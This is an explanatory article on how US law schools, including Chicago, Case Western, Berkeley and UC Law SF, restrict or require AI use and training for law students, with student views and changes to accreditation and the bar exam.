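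William Hubbard, who chairs the University of Chicago Law School's AI committee, says in *UChicago Law Unveils New AI Strategy* that shortcuts can be very useful to a lawyer but are "very, very damaging" to a student, who learns by doing things the hard way. The school adds that lawyers are least able to judge AI's output in their first year of law school. It consulted 15 alumni at law firms and AI companies and held focus groups with young associates. Hubbard had expected conflicting advice, but they all told him not to let AI compromise students' learning.

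Students do most of their reading at home, where the ban doesn't apply and they can ask AI to summarise every case. Chicago doesn't try to stop them, and it welcomes some uses, such as having AI write practice questions. It relies on cold-calling in class and closed exams to expose anyone who hasn't done the reading.

Bobby Chesney, dean of the University of Texas law school, made a similar argument to his faculty in June. Bloomberg Government's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026) quotes him calling class time "the sole context in which a professor can be certain" that a student is learning without AI. He also wants students to learn to use AI.

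The University of California, Berkeley, went further on written work with a May 2026 policy that forbids students to use AI even to brainstorm, suggest a structure for a paper or translate documents into English. Main criticises this approach and prefers the one in Indiana University's computer science courses, where students may use AI but lose marks if they can't explain what it produced and why they relied on it. Chicago checks much the same thing with its questions about research papers.

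### Schools that require AI training

In early 2025, Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland began requiring every first-year law student to earn a certificate in legal AI through a two-day seminar and an exam, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case Western Law Requires First-Year Students to Pass AI Seminar* (2025). In 2026, it also required all first-year law students to design and build a legal technology tool, according to National Law Review's *Case Western Reserve University Becomes First Law School to Require Every 1L* (2026).

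| School | Required AI training | When |
|---|---|---|
| Case Western Reserve | Seminar and exam, then building a tool | First year, since 2025 |
| Chicago | Part of the research and writing course | First year |
| Suffolk (Boston) | Exercises in a required course | First year |
| UC Law San Francisco | Six sessions, without academic credit | Second year, from the class of 2029 |

Case Western teaches AI mainly because it expects its graduates to find it everywhere in practice. Matthew Salerno, who teaches lawyering skills there, says in Case Western Reserve University's *Setting the bar* (2025) that students learn to use AI as a resource and "not as a replacement for critical thinking". Mississippi College and Quinnipiac have since added similar AI certificates. Suffolk's more cautious exercises teach students that AI can help with brainstorming and outlines but isn't yet reliable for final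 drafts or legal analysis, according to The National Jurist's *AI enters the classroom as law schools prep students*.

Students at Case Western Reserve University built practical tools. The university's *Preparing students for the future of law with AI* (2026) reports that Jamie Werner won a competition with a program that tracks local court rules and individual judges' standing orders. Werner said the AI sometimes ignored instructions or made things up, which is useful for a future lawyer to learn before working with clients. Sophie Kwiatkowski, who earned an honourable mention, had never written code.

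Her success is a slight reason not to start so early. If a literature graduate can build a working tool during a short course, students elsewhere can probably catch up just as fast in their second year or at work. It takes much longer to learn to tell whether an answer is right.

UC Law SF (2026) put the course in the second year because students by then have a foundation in legal reasoning, research and writing. This timing fits the evidence best, since the Minnesota students who learned as much with AI as without it had all finished their first year. The school made the course required because otherwise only students who already like technology would take it.

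Still, Chicago and Case Western differ less than their announcements suggest. Both teach AI to first-years, and Case Western's original seminar took only two days. They disagree mainly over whether a school should also keep AI out of the rest of the first year. Neither has shown that its graduates reason better, since Chicago's experiment began only this autumn and Case Western's only evidence so far is staff and student enthusiasm.

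UC Law SF's dean, Morris Ratner, says employers treat skill with technology as "a critical differentiator for job applicants". Training in it could help one graduate get a job ahead of another, until every school offers it. It would add jobs only if it made beginners so productive that firms wanted more of them.

### What students say

The University of Chicago Law School asked ten of its new students about AI for *What Role Should AI Play in Legal Education?* (2026). Three welcomed the ban on devices or the return to pen and paper, and none objected. Maya Vibhakar said she had seen AI "used as such a crutch in college". Drew Basile called AI a timesaver but worried that handing work to it would damage the process of learning to think like a lawyer.

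Others were keener to use AI. Grant Booker hoped it would help him turn his notes into outlines, though some professors would say students do much of their learning by making those outlines. Madison Van Doren builds her own AI tools and chose her school partly because she could keep doing so there.

The school picked these ten students, all of whom had chosen to go there, so their comments don't show how common each view is among law students. At Case Western, Aabid Shivji said the AI training felt more like learning "a practical job tool" than studying law. He had already used AI for research in an externship, a placement with a legal employer. The students at both schools mostly talked about learning, not about whether there would be jobs.

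### Accreditation and the bar exam

The American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, has changed a rule that affects training but isn't specific to AI. From the 2026–27 academic year, schools must use assessments that give students feedback during their courses as well as final grades. Indisputably's *New ABA Standard 314 on Assessment of Student Learning* reproduces the text, which has a separate provision for courses in the first third of the degree. First-year law courses have traditionally relied on a single exam at the end, so students could go months without learning that they had misread a case. More feedback in school could replace some of the correction that associates used to get from partners on routine work.

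In 2025, the ABA's legal education council also proposed doubling the required credits in experiential courses, such as clinics, to 12. Several deans and law professors objected, according to TaxProf Blog's *ABA Expansion of Experiential Learning Accreditation Requirement* (2025). Clinics are probably the closest thing a school has to a junior associate's apprenticeship, because students work for real clients under an experienced lawyer. Chicago gives its clinics AI tools so that students first use AI on a real case under close supervision.

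The ABA's influence is weakening in some states. In January 2026, the supreme courts of Texas and Florida stopped requiring new lawyers to have a degree from an ABA-accredited school, according to the New York State Bar Association's *The Threat to ABA Accreditation of Legal Education*.

The bar exam is changing too. States began using a new version, the NextGen exam, in July 2026, and it will fully replace the older uniform exam by July 2028, according to The National Jurist's *NextGen Bar Exam*. NCBE, which writes the exam, says in *About NextGen* that the skills covered include legal research and writing, but also advising clients, negotiating and managing client relationships. NCBE decided on the redesign before ChatGPT came out, so it isn't a response to AI.

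The new exam may push schools to spend more time on skills that lawyers will still need when AI does the research. But it tests whether someone is ready to start practising, and much of what the young lawyers in Roberts's warning stand to lose is what they would have learned in the years after that.
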